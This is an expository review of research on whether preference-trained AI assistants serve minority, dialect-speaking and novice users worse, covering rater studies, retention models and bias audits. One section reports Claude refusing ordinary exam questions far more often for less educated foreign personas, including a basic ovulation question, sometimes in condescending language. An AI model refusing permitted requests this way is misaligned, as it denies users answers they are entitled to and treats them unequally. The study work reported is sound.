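Their most direct test of the premise was a simulation in which 100 participants chose a model for everyone. When all 100 were white, they chose differently than non-white Americans would have. Non-white Americans did worse under that choice than when the 100 were representative of the country, even though the population as a whole did slightly better.

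The participants did agree that an assistant should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving the importance of these qualities average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their answers on whether it should reflect their values averaged 54 and were spread widely across the scale.

### When nobody offers the other answer

Raters can also seem to agree because they had little to choose from. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the polling company YouGov. Participants read everyday requests to a chatbot, each with four possible replies. Three took different positions on a question of values. For instance, a reply to someone struggling with a loss might draw on religious faith, offer secular comfort or balance the two. The fourth was the default reply from a Llama model.

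In every country, many people leaned towards traditional replies and many towards secular ones. People were similarly split between replies that stressed security and those that stressed self-expression. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular, self-expressive side, compared with only 41% of the participants' scores.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 requests, and about seven of those 20 would have concerned each of the two value scales. If participants had chosen at random among the three written replies, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey is therefore better evidence that people differ than of how firmly any one person holds a preference.

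The uniformity of the models matters because annotators usually compare replies that a model wrote. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking a model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. A religious user who picks the best of four secular replies looks like a satisfied secular user, and a thumbs-up on a single reply is even less informative.

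The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies. Researchers can therefore check whether people disagree about the same replies, which is difficult with PRISM because its participants wrote their own questions.

### From a group average to a person

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The same 104 American raters each judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed these ratings together with ratings of 990 similar conversations, some of them given by raters in India.

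In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when they got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. A sample with few Black raters would have understated the objection.

But inferring what a particular person thinks from these group averages would be a mistake, which statisticians call the *ecological fallacy*. Suppose a developer guesses that every Black rater found the reply unsafe and that no white rater did. The guess is right for 16 people in each group, or 32 out of 48, and wrong for the remaining third. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate a large gap, so race will usually be a poorer guide than it is here.

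Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to. An average for all women, or for all Asian raters, would hide both patterns. These estimates are based on few people, though, since only 24 raters were East Asian and 46 were South Asian.

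### How much demographics explain

Homan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model whose only inputs were the rater and the conversation for each rating. It accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to just 60.4%.

The small increase means that a developer who already knows how someone rates learns little more from their demographics. Demographics could still matter, because a separate term for each rater already captures anything constant about that person, including any effect of their background on how strict they are. Demographics and phase by themselves accounted for 28%, but the share due to demographics alone is unclear because phase had the largest effect, and the phases differed in their raters and partly in their conversations.

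Ignoring differences between individuals causes the opposite problem. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 13,036 ratings from 262 people of how offensive Reddit comments were. Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters did on a five-point scale. The analysis allowed for differences between comments but treated each person's ratings as if they came from separate people.

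That makes a result look more certain than it is. The usual correction divides the number of ratings by

1 + (ratings per person − 1) × correlation between one person's ratings

Each person gave about 50 ratings. If the correlation between ratings from the same person were 0.2, a figure assumed here for illustration, the effective sample size for comparing groups would be 13,036 divided by 10.8, or about 1,200 ratings. The margins of error would be more than three times as wide as with 13,036 independent ratings.

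*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed these ratings and three other datasets of offensive or hateful text, this time allowing for differences between individuals. In Pei and Jurgens's data and in a dataset on hate speech, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect by itself. This doesn't prove the effects are zero, because the method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects.

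Some effects appeared only for certain texts. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. But when Maurer and colleagues split 4,309 raters from another dataset into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. The only characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves was an attitude, how much a rater cared about protecting people from harm.

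Demographics can still help a developer who knows nothing else about a person. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted individual raters' scores about 10% more accurately after adding demographic information, and their best version had an average error of 0.77 points. An earlier system by Gordon and colleagues, which also used each rater's identity, had an error of 0.61. Adding identity did not improve Fleisig and colleagues' model, so whether it helps depends on how a system uses it.

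These results weaken the premise for broad demographic groups but don't refute it. A sample that lacks older users or Black users may rate most answers much as a representative sample would, but misjudge a few that matter a great deal to the missing users. The evidence also comes mostly from judgments of offensive text, and people may disagree less about answers to a tax question, or disagree for other reasons.

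### Scores, choices and comments

All these studies depend on how the researchers asked for an opinion. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had 13 people score individual answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 choose between pairs of the same answers. For 500 pairs, they checked whether the answer with the higher score was also the one people chose, counting ties as a third possible verdict. The two methods agreed on only 41% of pairs, compared with the roughly 33% expected if the verdicts had been unrelated.

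Most of the disagreements involved a tie under one method but not the other. The two methods produced opposite winners for 14% of pairs. Since different people did the scoring and the choosing, some of the disagreement may come from differences between people. But when GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, did both tasks for 42,000 pairs, its scores and choices agreed 42% of the time, so the method can matter even with a single judge.

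People can also contradict themselves. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study scored the assistants 4.58 out of 5 on average, but their general comments in the same interviews were lukewarm, averaging 1.97 on a three-point scale when another model graded them. Llama had the highest score of the six assistants but the second-worst comments, while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest score and the second-best comments.

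Ratings are hard to compare across groups of users. If novices give an answer 90 out of 100 and experts give it 70, the novices may like it more, or they may just score more generously. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids that problem, but it doesn't show whether they found either answer good enough.

### Novices and experts judging the same answers

The comparison between specialists and non-specialists matters most for the worry about novices, but it is among the least studied. In DICES, safety specialists at Google labelled the same 350 conversations as the crowd and disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the specialists said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The reverse happened in 4%.

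Greater knowledge is only one possible reason. The specialists also write the guidelines that Google's raters follow, so they may have been applying company policy. A majority vote also hides concern within the crowd, since a conversation that 40% of raters consider unsafe may still count as safe. And expertise in safety policy is different from knowledge of a question's subject, such as medicine or tax law.

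Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, come closer to the comparison. They took 90 questions that people had posted on a counselling site and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The answers were rated by 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists, who weren't told that AI had written some of them. Both groups generally rated the AI answers higher, including for clarity and support, so professional knowledge didn't reverse the preference here.

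But each therapist rated answers to only three questions, too few to show whether therapists liked the AI answers as much as users did. The ratings also didn't capture everything the therapists thought about using AI. Only about a quarter would recommend it to patients even for general information about mental health, and 70% were "extremely unlikely" to recommend it for the kind of advice given in therapy.

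Among the ordinary users, experience of being in therapy significantly predicted how much more they liked the AI answer than the therapist's, but age, gender and education didn't. Compared with people who had never been in therapy, those with less than a year of it had about a fifth of the odds of giving a rating more favourable to ChatGPT. This fits the idea that relevant experience matters more than demographics, but the evidence is weak because only about 34 people had less than a year of therapy and the effect didn't appear for Gemini's answers. Having been a patient also doesn't mean someone knows how to judge a therapist's advice.

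A more direct test would give novices and experts the same correct answers, some with the background explained and some without, and then check what each person could do with them. None of the studies above did this, so for novices the premise rests mainly on the everyday observation that beginners need explanations that experts would rather skip.

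## How training on pooled feedback can disadvantage a minority

The third premise of the first argument is that training on everyone's feedback together favours the groups that supply most of it. This follows almost from arithmetic alone if a system gives everyone the same answer. But an assistant can answer each request differently, so the premise needs more support for assistants.

### Averages and group size

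Machine learning usually aims to minimize average *loss*, where loss is a number that measures how bad an answer was. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analysed what this does to groups of different sizes. If group k supplies a share α_k of the data and has an average loss of R_k, then

average loss = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + α₃R₃ + …

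so each group's share of the data is its implicit weight. If one group supplies 90% of the data, training will accept a change that lowers that group's loss by 1 even if it raises the loss of the other 10% by 8, because the average still falls by 0.1. *Worst-group risk* is the largest of the R values, and it can be high while the average is low.

A minority of the data can be a majority of the people. Occasional users of the invented assistant are in this position.

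### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues then asked what happens if people who get bad answers stop using the product and so stop supplying data. In their model, each group changes from one round of training to the next by the rule

users next round = users now × retention + newcomers

where retention is the fraction of users who stay, and falls as their loss rises. The developer retrains the system on whoever is there.

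In the simplest case, one group wants the answer −1, the other wants +1, and the system must give everyone the same number. A user's loss is the squared distance between the answer given and the answer they wanted, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). The answer with the lowest average loss is the mean of what users want. If the groups are equal in size, that mean is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays. If each group starts with 1,000 users and gains 632 each round, both remain at 1,000.

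Now suppose that 1,200 users want +1 and 800 want −1. The mean is 0.2, so the loss is 0.64 (0.8²) for the larger group and 1.44 (1.2²) for the smaller one. The larger group keeps 53% of its users and the smaller group keeps 24%. The table shows what happens next with these invented numbers.

| Round | Want +1 | Want −1 | Larger group's share | Answer | Larger group's retention | Smaller group's retention |
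|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,200 | 800 | 60.0% | 0.20 | 53% | 24% |
| 1 | 1,265 | 822 | 60.6% | 0.21 | 54% | 23% |
| 2 | 1,312 | 821 | 61.5% | 0.23 | 55% | 22% |
| 10 | 1,886 | 734 | 72.0% | 0.44 | 73% | 13% |
| 20 | 3,955 | 671 | 85.5% | 0.71 | 92% | 5% |

The smaller group doesn't vanish, because 632 new people join it every round. But by round 20, 94% of its members are newcomers, and hardly any of them will come back. A developer who looked only at the number of new users would see no difference between the groups.

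Even if the groups start out equal, a small chance difference between them can grow. Suppose chance puts one group 10 users above 1,000 and the other 10 below. About 37% of the surplus, or 3.7 users, stays for the next round, which by itself would soon make the groups equal again. But the answer also moves 0.01 towards the larger group. This lowers that group's loss by 0.02, so about 7.4 more of its members stay. The surplus therefore grows from 10 to about 11, and it keeps growing by roughly a tenth each round.

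Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general test for equal groups with equal losses. The equal split is unstable when

sensitivity of losses to group shares > number of groups × (1 − retention) / (rate at which retention falls as loss rises)

For the two groups here, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2 × 0.632 / 0.368, or about 3.4. Any small disturbance will therefore push the system towards one group's preferred answer. In another simulation, a classifier was trained on two groups of equal size and initially served both equally well. Random differences in accuracy were enough to start the same process, and in most runs accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

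How much minimizing the average loss disadvantages a minority depends on the loss function. If the loss is distance rather than squared distance, the best single answer is the median, which moves all the way to the larger group's choice as soon as that group has one extra member. Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention rule can make an equal split stable in that case. Similarly, when a developer chooses between two versions of an assistant, everyone gets the version that 51% of the feedback favours.

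### An experiment with autocomplete

As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed an objective that ignores every example with a loss below some threshold and squares the excess above it. Examples with high losses then have the most influence on training, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues compare the objective's aim, protecting the worst-off group, to John Rawls's theory of justice. A weakness is that the objective also gives extra weight to outliers and to people who deliberately feed the system bad data.

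They tested it on autocomplete, using 366,361 tweets that an automatic method had sorted into African American English and Standard American English. They used the tweets to train ten bigram models, which predict each word from only the word before it. Each model combined one of two objectives (the usual average or the robust one) with one of five mixtures, in which African American English made up between 10% and 90% of the tweets.

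Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects on an on-screen keyboard that offered suggestions. Fifty workers tried each combination of model and dialect, giving 1,000 responses. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The team used these answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for any mixture of users, and then simulated many rounds.

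In the simulation, the robust objective raised the minority dialect's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss didn't quite measure what pleased them.

Nobody left a product in this experiment, and the workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing. The satisfaction question asked about the paid task as a whole, not just the suggestions. The experiment also used a bigram model, which is about as favourable to the argument as a language model can be. It predicts each word from only the one before, which usually isn't enough to identify the dialect, so speakers of both dialects get the same suggestions.

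### Search engines and online shops

*User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined whether recommendation algorithms that learn from pooled behaviour serve active and inactive shoppers equally well, using Amazon data on beauty products, groceries and health products. Most shoppers had few recorded interactions. In the beauty data, for instance, only 15% had at least ten, and fewer than 4% had at least twenty. All four algorithms served the most active 5% of users considerably better than the other 95%. The result was similar when the team picked the top 5% by total spending or by their most expensive purchase.

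Li and colleagues think the gap arises because active users dominate training. But a system also has more data on someone with thirty purchases than on someone with five, so it would predict the more active shopper's tastes better even if every shopper had equal weight in training. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Similarly, an assistant that remembers past conversations could serve daily users better than occasional ones even if both groups had equal weight in training.

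The team then re-ranked the recommendations under a limit on the gap between the groups. When this cut the gap in accuracy to less than a quarter of its original size, overall accuracy rose, because most users belonged to the group that gained. However, *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), which reproduced this work, reports that how well the re-ranking works depends heavily on how the developer defines the two groups.

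The evidence on demographic groups is mixed. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, found differences in recommendation accuracy between demographic groups in two datasets, but the larger group didn't always do better. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) replicated the study and found worse recommendations for women and older users. People from countries with more users in the data got better recommendations, but there was no such trend for GDP. This fits the idea that pooled feedback can disadvantage a minority, since it points to representation in the data more than to wealth. The strongest predictor of recommendation quality was how much a person used the service, although poor recommendations may also lead people to use a service less.

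*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) found much less inequality among users of Microsoft's search engine Bing. The study analysed 32 million views of results pages by 4 million American users in February 2016. It inferred satisfaction from behaviour, such as whether people rephrased a query or spent more than 30 seconds on a result. Men and women were equally satisfied. Older users at first appeared clearly more satisfied than younger ones, but most of that gap disappeared when the study compared only searches with the same query, results and final click.

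In a separate analysis, the team compared pairs of people of different ages who had entered the same query. The probability that the older person was more satisfied was always close to 50%. The two oldest age groups made up 86% of users, so the small remaining gap favours the larger groups. But the team found the same trend at a competing search engine and suspects that unmeasured differences, such as reading speed, explain it.

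This finding is reassuring partly because of the method. The matched comparison included only searches that ended with a successful click on the same result, so it left out those in which people found nothing useful and couldn't have shown that one group fails more often. The team also dropped users whose searches didn't fit their stated age or gender, who are probably the people a system trained on typical behaviour is most likely to misjudge.

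### Dialects before and after tuning

There is less evidence about language models, and much of it concerns older models. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested nine small open models from 2023 at different stages of training. The models had to name a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about the word without using certain forbidden words. The players were from the United States, India and Nigeria.

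Before tuning, the models were right only about 5% or 8% of the time, depending on the model family, and the gap between dialects was about 1 percentage point. After tuning, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Nearly all of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In one model, this stage raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference tuning had a much smaller effect, though it gave one model a further significant gain in American English.

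This is weak evidence about user feedback. Three of the four finished assistants learned from the preferences of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rather than people's. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preferences, but Meta had not released the intermediate version needed to isolate their effect. Some widening was also likely whatever the training data, because models that start out failing more than 90% of the time have little room for a gap between dialects. Speakers of all three dialects gained from the tuning that opened the largest gaps, so American English speakers did not benefit at the others' expense.

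In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language, a newer name for the dialect in the autocomplete study. All 17 models were worse at picking the better answer after the rewriting. Their accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

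A few of the errors were serious. One reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but to an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models also scored mainstream English answers above the same answers in African American Language, even when the prompt was in African American Language. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to reply in mainstream English. Speakers of the dialect would not necessarily object to that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used African American Language as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

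The software rules may account for part of these results. Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated social media posts altered by the spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the odd text may have affected the reward models' scores. Mire and colleagues also used real tweets and speech in the dialect, paired with human-written mainstream versions. On these, six reward models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no significant difference.

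Bias in a reward model also doesn't always reach the assistant. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Starling with questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' favourability ratings in a 2023 poll, with a correlation of 0.85. But Starling did not acquire the same ranking, probably because such questions were rare in its training. A reward model's bias against a dialect might have just as little effect if the dialect is rare in the training prompts.

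Meta's deployed social chatbots answered Hindi speakers in English and sometimes added translations that nobody had requested. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. They collected extra comparisons to correct this and built further training examples from failures in real conversations. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and the share with unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%. These results show that the developer could nearly eliminate the problem, though they don't measure how often ordinary Hindi speakers had it.

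### Why groups need not compete

The Hindi repair illustrates the main objection to the third premise. In Hashimoto and colleagues' example, the two groups compete because the system gives everyone the same number. If it could tell the groups apart, it would give −1 to one and +1 to the other, and neither would have any loss.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, wrote down a more general version of the problem. If the system can make a separate decision θ for each of two groups, a and b, it minimizes

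α_a L_a(θ_a) + α_b L_b(θ_b)

where L is each group's average loss. Since each term depends on a different θ, the system can minimize them separately, and the group shares make no difference as long as neither is zero.

The shares matter again when something links the two decisions, such as a single cut-off score for everyone or, less obviously, a fairness rule that requires a lender to approve the same percentage of applicants from each group. Zhang, Tekin and their co-authors prove that if, with the decisions linked, a group's growth brings it better decisions and the other group worse ones, a group whose share begins to shrink will keep shrinking.

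A large language model is much closer to the case of separate decisions because its input includes the user's own words. It can learn to answer Hindi in Hindi and English in English without a compromise between them. Pooled training can even help smaller groups. Tülu 2, another model in Ryan and colleagues' study, was meant to learn from English examples, but about 13% of its fine-tuning data was in other languages. Training improved its reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, and its performance on a second question-answering task in six of them. On reading comprehension, English improved most, so the model didn't get better in other languages by getting worse in English.

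### Where the conflict remains

The objection fails when the request doesn't reveal which answer the user needs. A novice and an expert may type the same question about a tenancy deposit. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, and nothing in the conversation distinguishes the two groups. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

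Reinforcement learning doesn't then give answer A to 70% of people. It typically maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. If that version was equally likely to give either answer, the fully trained assistant will choose A over B with odds of

e^(0.85/β) to 1

When β is 1, the odds stay at the original 70 to 30. When β is 0.1, they rise to nearly 5,000 to 1, so the 30% almost never get the answer they prefer. Pooled preference tuning can therefore act more like a majority vote than an average, even though the reward model represented the disagreement accurately. An assistant that has learned to ask the user a question or remember earlier conversations could avoid this.

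Groups can also lose out when they supply too little data for the model to learn what they need. All four assistants in Ryan and colleagues' study became worse at answering questions in Bengali, by between 0.8% and 12.7%. Tülu 2's fine-tuning data contained only 71 examples in Bengali. The data for Zephyr, another of the assistants, contained none and was 99.9% English, and Zephyr became significantly worse at answering questions in six of the nine languages. The assistants had learned from other people's examples and lost some of their earlier ability. Bengali speakers had not been outvoted, since their language was identifiable from the text.

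Habits learned in one kind of conversation can also spread to others. Meta's assistant learned from predicted heart reactions to say goodbye more often, and it did so even with people who hadn't finished talking. Length, cheerfulness and willingness to ask questions could spread in the same way. If frequent users reward short answers without explanations, novices may get them too, even to questions that frequent users never ask.

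Finally, some of a developer's decisions apply to everyone. A company that releases one default version with one set of standing instructions can't favor a different group for each request. Hashimoto and colleagues' example of a single shared number fits such decisions much better than it fits the training of a large model.

The Hindi failure shows that being able to tell groups apart isn't enough either. The model could detect that someone was writing in Hindi, but the reward model still scored an English reply higher. This didn't require any conflict between English and Hindi speakers, and the team mostly fixed it by adding more Hindi data. A small group with the same problem would depend on someone at the company noticing it.

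### Users who stay

The retention loop depends on people leaving when the answers are bad. Many can't easily leave, for instance because their employer provides only one assistant or the alternatives handle their language even worse. If the return rate in the two-group case were 37% for both groups, however bad the answers were, a chance surplus of 10 users would shrink to fewer than 4 by the next round instead of growing to 11.

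That would stop the gap from growing, but the smaller group would still be served worse. If 60% of newcomers wanted +1 and 40% wanted −1, the answer would stay at 0.2. The smaller group would have a loss of 1.44 in every round, compared with 0.64 for the larger one, and the developer would see no difference in retention.

Some people keep using the system but adapt to it. Mire and colleagues cite interviews and other qualitative studies in which African American Language speakers described switching to mainstream English before they used a chatbot or speech recognizer, because it gave them better results. Some found this extra work frustrating and felt the technology treated them as outsiders.

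Switching dialects improves the answers these users get, but it also hides the problem from the developer. Their requests enter the training data as mainstream English, so the data contains less of their dialect and less information about who is asking. If they have to rephrase a question several times, the extra messages may even count as deeper engagement.

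## Whether assistants answer some users worse

If the first argument is right, assistants serve frequent, knowledgeable users better than everyone else, and the gap in quality should be measurable. Researchers look for such gaps in two ways. In a *profile test*, they ask a model the same question word for word and change only the information they give it about the person asking. In a *wording test*, they keep the aim of the request the same and change how it is written.

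Profile tests are easier to interpret because, apart from chance, only the description of the user can explain a difference in the answers. Wording tests are closer to everyday use, since people rarely introduce themselves to an assistant but always reveal something through how they write. However, changing the wording can also change the request, so an answer may be worse because the model had less information rather than because it treated the person differently.

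### A neuroscientist and a villager

Some of the largest gaps between users come from a test of models from 2024. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short first-person biographies before 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple-choice. In one biography, a neuroscientist from Boston mentioned her Harvard doctorate. In another, a man called Alexei said in broken English that he fished and repaired old cars in a small Russian village. The researchers also asked every question without a biography as a baseline.

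Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. All three answered fewer questions about common misconceptions correctly when the user's biography described someone less educated or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy fell most for people who were both. On the science questions, Claude also did worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed.

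To isolate the effect of education, the team wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table shows how often Claude answered correctly.

| Biography | Science questions | Misconception questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 78.2% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 74.1% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 77.4% |
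| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 66.2% |

On the science questions, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower for the less educated American than for the educated one, and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one. GPT-4 showed no significant differences with these biographies. Llama's science score fell from 88.7% to between 66% and 77% when any of the four biographies was included, and it was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. Llama is a small model, and the drop was probably due more to the distraction of extra text than to bias against the users described.

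Part of Claude's gap comes from refusals, which counted as failures to answer correctly. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans, 3.8% from educated foreigners and 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused less than 2% of the time for every group. In one case, Claude wouldn't say when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, because the question had nothing to do with the user's interest in fishing and cars. It answered the same question correctly for everyone else.

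Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read Claude's refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to educated users. The 43.74% is a share of refusals, so such language appeared in a much smaller share of all answers to less educated users.

In several of the published examples, Claude also seems to have treated the first-person biography as a role to play, rather than talking down to the user. One reply mentions "us country folk", and another explains what people worry about "in my village". These are still bad answers, but they don't show contempt for the user. The role-playing could also have lowered accuracy, since a model imitating someone with little schooling may choose the wrong answer on purpose.

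Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that model-written biographies tend towards caricature and that people don't usually introduce themselves this way. But they point out that assistants with a memory feature do collect personal details, which makes the test more relevant than it first appears. They published the work in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026, when the models were already two years old. The 25-point gap comes from one of those models and one type of user, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models.

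### Simpler explanations for poorer students

A model can also give everyone a correct answer but explain it differently depending on the user. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 invented student profiles from India and 100 from the United States. The profiles included income, gender, disability and type of college, plus details such as caste and language of schooling in India or race in the United States. Four models, three from OpenAI and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, explained the same mathematics and science problems to each student. In a second task, the models chose which of five problems, ranging from easy to hard, would suit the student.

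Gupta and colleagues scored the explanations with three readability formulas, which use the length of words and sentences to estimate the school grade a reader would need. All four models gave high-income students more complex explanations than they gave low-income students. For example, on problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.23 for high-income Americans and 10.62 for low-income Americans. For Indians, the grades were 11.11 and 10.68.

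Income effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations across the models and tasks. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.21 means that a randomly chosen explanation for a high-income student is more complex than one for a low-income student 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For the 0.81 effect, which came from the task of choosing a problem, the figure is 72%.

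Caste, race and gender mostly had no significant effect. Three of the models gave simpler explanations to Indian students schooled in Hindi or a regional language, although every prompt was in English. Disabled students usually got simpler explanations too, but one model gave disabled Indian students more complex ones. The gap between the most privileged and most marginalized profiles reached 2.55 grade levels. This gap exaggerates the typical difference because it compares the extremes of a large set, and chance partly determines which profiles end up there.

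A simpler explanation isn't necessarily worse. Readability formulas give a lower grade level both to an explanation that covers everything in plain words, which could help a student still learning English, and to one that leaves out the hard part.

One pair of explanations shows that the readability grade is a poor measure of quality. Qwen explained a circuit problem at grade 18.66 to a high-income city student at an elite engineering college, and at grade 8.42 to a disabled, low-income rural student at a state college. The explanation for the rural student started with what a lamp and a capacitor do and hit its length limit before the later steps, so that student missed them. But both explanations made the same physics mistake, which a readability formula can't detect. They subtracted the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor, when the correct figure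 for this circuit is about 173. The more advanced explanation reached the right final answer despite this error.

Simplifying an explanation helps when it keeps the content and the assistant has some evidence that the student needs it. If a student confuses voltage with current, the assistant has learned what to explain. Her income is much weaker evidence, especially if she has passed a competitive entrance exam. She could ask for a harder explanation, but only if she realizes that other students are getting one. This audit did not test whether such students learn less.

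### When users don't describe themselves

Most users never tell an assistant their income or race, so the size of a gap depends heavily on how that information reaches the model. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, conveyed the same age, gender or race to seven models in six ways. They asked for medical, legal and salary advice, moral judgements and help with political writing, and checked 24 combinations of task and characteristic.

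When users stated the characteristic outright, the models' results differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. That number fell to 9 when the models instead saw an earlier conversation written by a real member of the group, and to 1 when the only clue was a name in the standing instructions. On two tasks, real conversations tended to lower the scores for white users and raise them for Black users, while outright statements did the reverse.

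*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Weeber et al., 2026) found that the size and direction of group differences depend on which cue signals the user's group. Dialect and explicit statements of identity had stronger effects than names and earlier conversations. Dialect is more worrying than explicit statements because people can choose not to mention their race but may find it tiring to keep changing how they write.

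Weeber and colleagues had more than ten million responses, enough to detect very small differences, so their count of significant differences doesn't show how large they are. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) measured how large such differences are. They took real conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants had reported their own backgrounds, and added a question about salary, benefits, health, law or politics to the end of each. Three open models had to answer with a number or a yes or no.

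The differences between groups were small. Even between the groups that differed most, the models changed at most 2.5 of 50 yes-or-no answers on average, and recommended salaries differed by no more than $571. Differences between individual conversations were much larger, up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points on the other questions. The topic of a conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. So a person can get noticeably different advice after discussing a holiday than after discussing a job search, a flaw that affects all groups.

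The differences may be small partly because models can't easily tell who is writing. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a stronger model from 2026, to guess the participants' backgrounds from a single conversation. It guessed their education level correctly 33% of the time, the same as chance, whereas always naming the most common level would have been right 60% of the time. It was better at guessing English proficiency, at 70% compared with 59%.

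This eases the worry about prejudice, but not the worry in the fourth premise of the first argument, that assistants don't make up for lopsided feedback by adapting to each user. An assistant that can't tell novices from experts can't discriminate against novices, but it also can't give them the background they lack. A single conversation provides little information about a user, though, and an assistant that remembers months of conversations could learn much more.

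Models also adapt their style only a little, as Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube captions from poorer and wealthier communities, then compared the models' completions with the originals on 94 features of style. The models picked up some differences in formality, but asking them to copy the writer's style hardly helped. When the prompt named the writer's social class, all four exaggerated the differences in style. On Reddit, for instance, they used even shorter words than the poorer writers when told the writer was poorer, and even longer words than the wealthier writers when told the writer was wealthier.

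Completing someone's post is different from answering her question, and a novice needs information more than an imitation of her style. But the exaggeration resembles Claude's replies to Alexei, because in both cases a label led the model to produce a stereotype. Telling an assistant more about its users therefore may not help the people it serves badly, and can make the answers they get worse.

### The same request in weaker English

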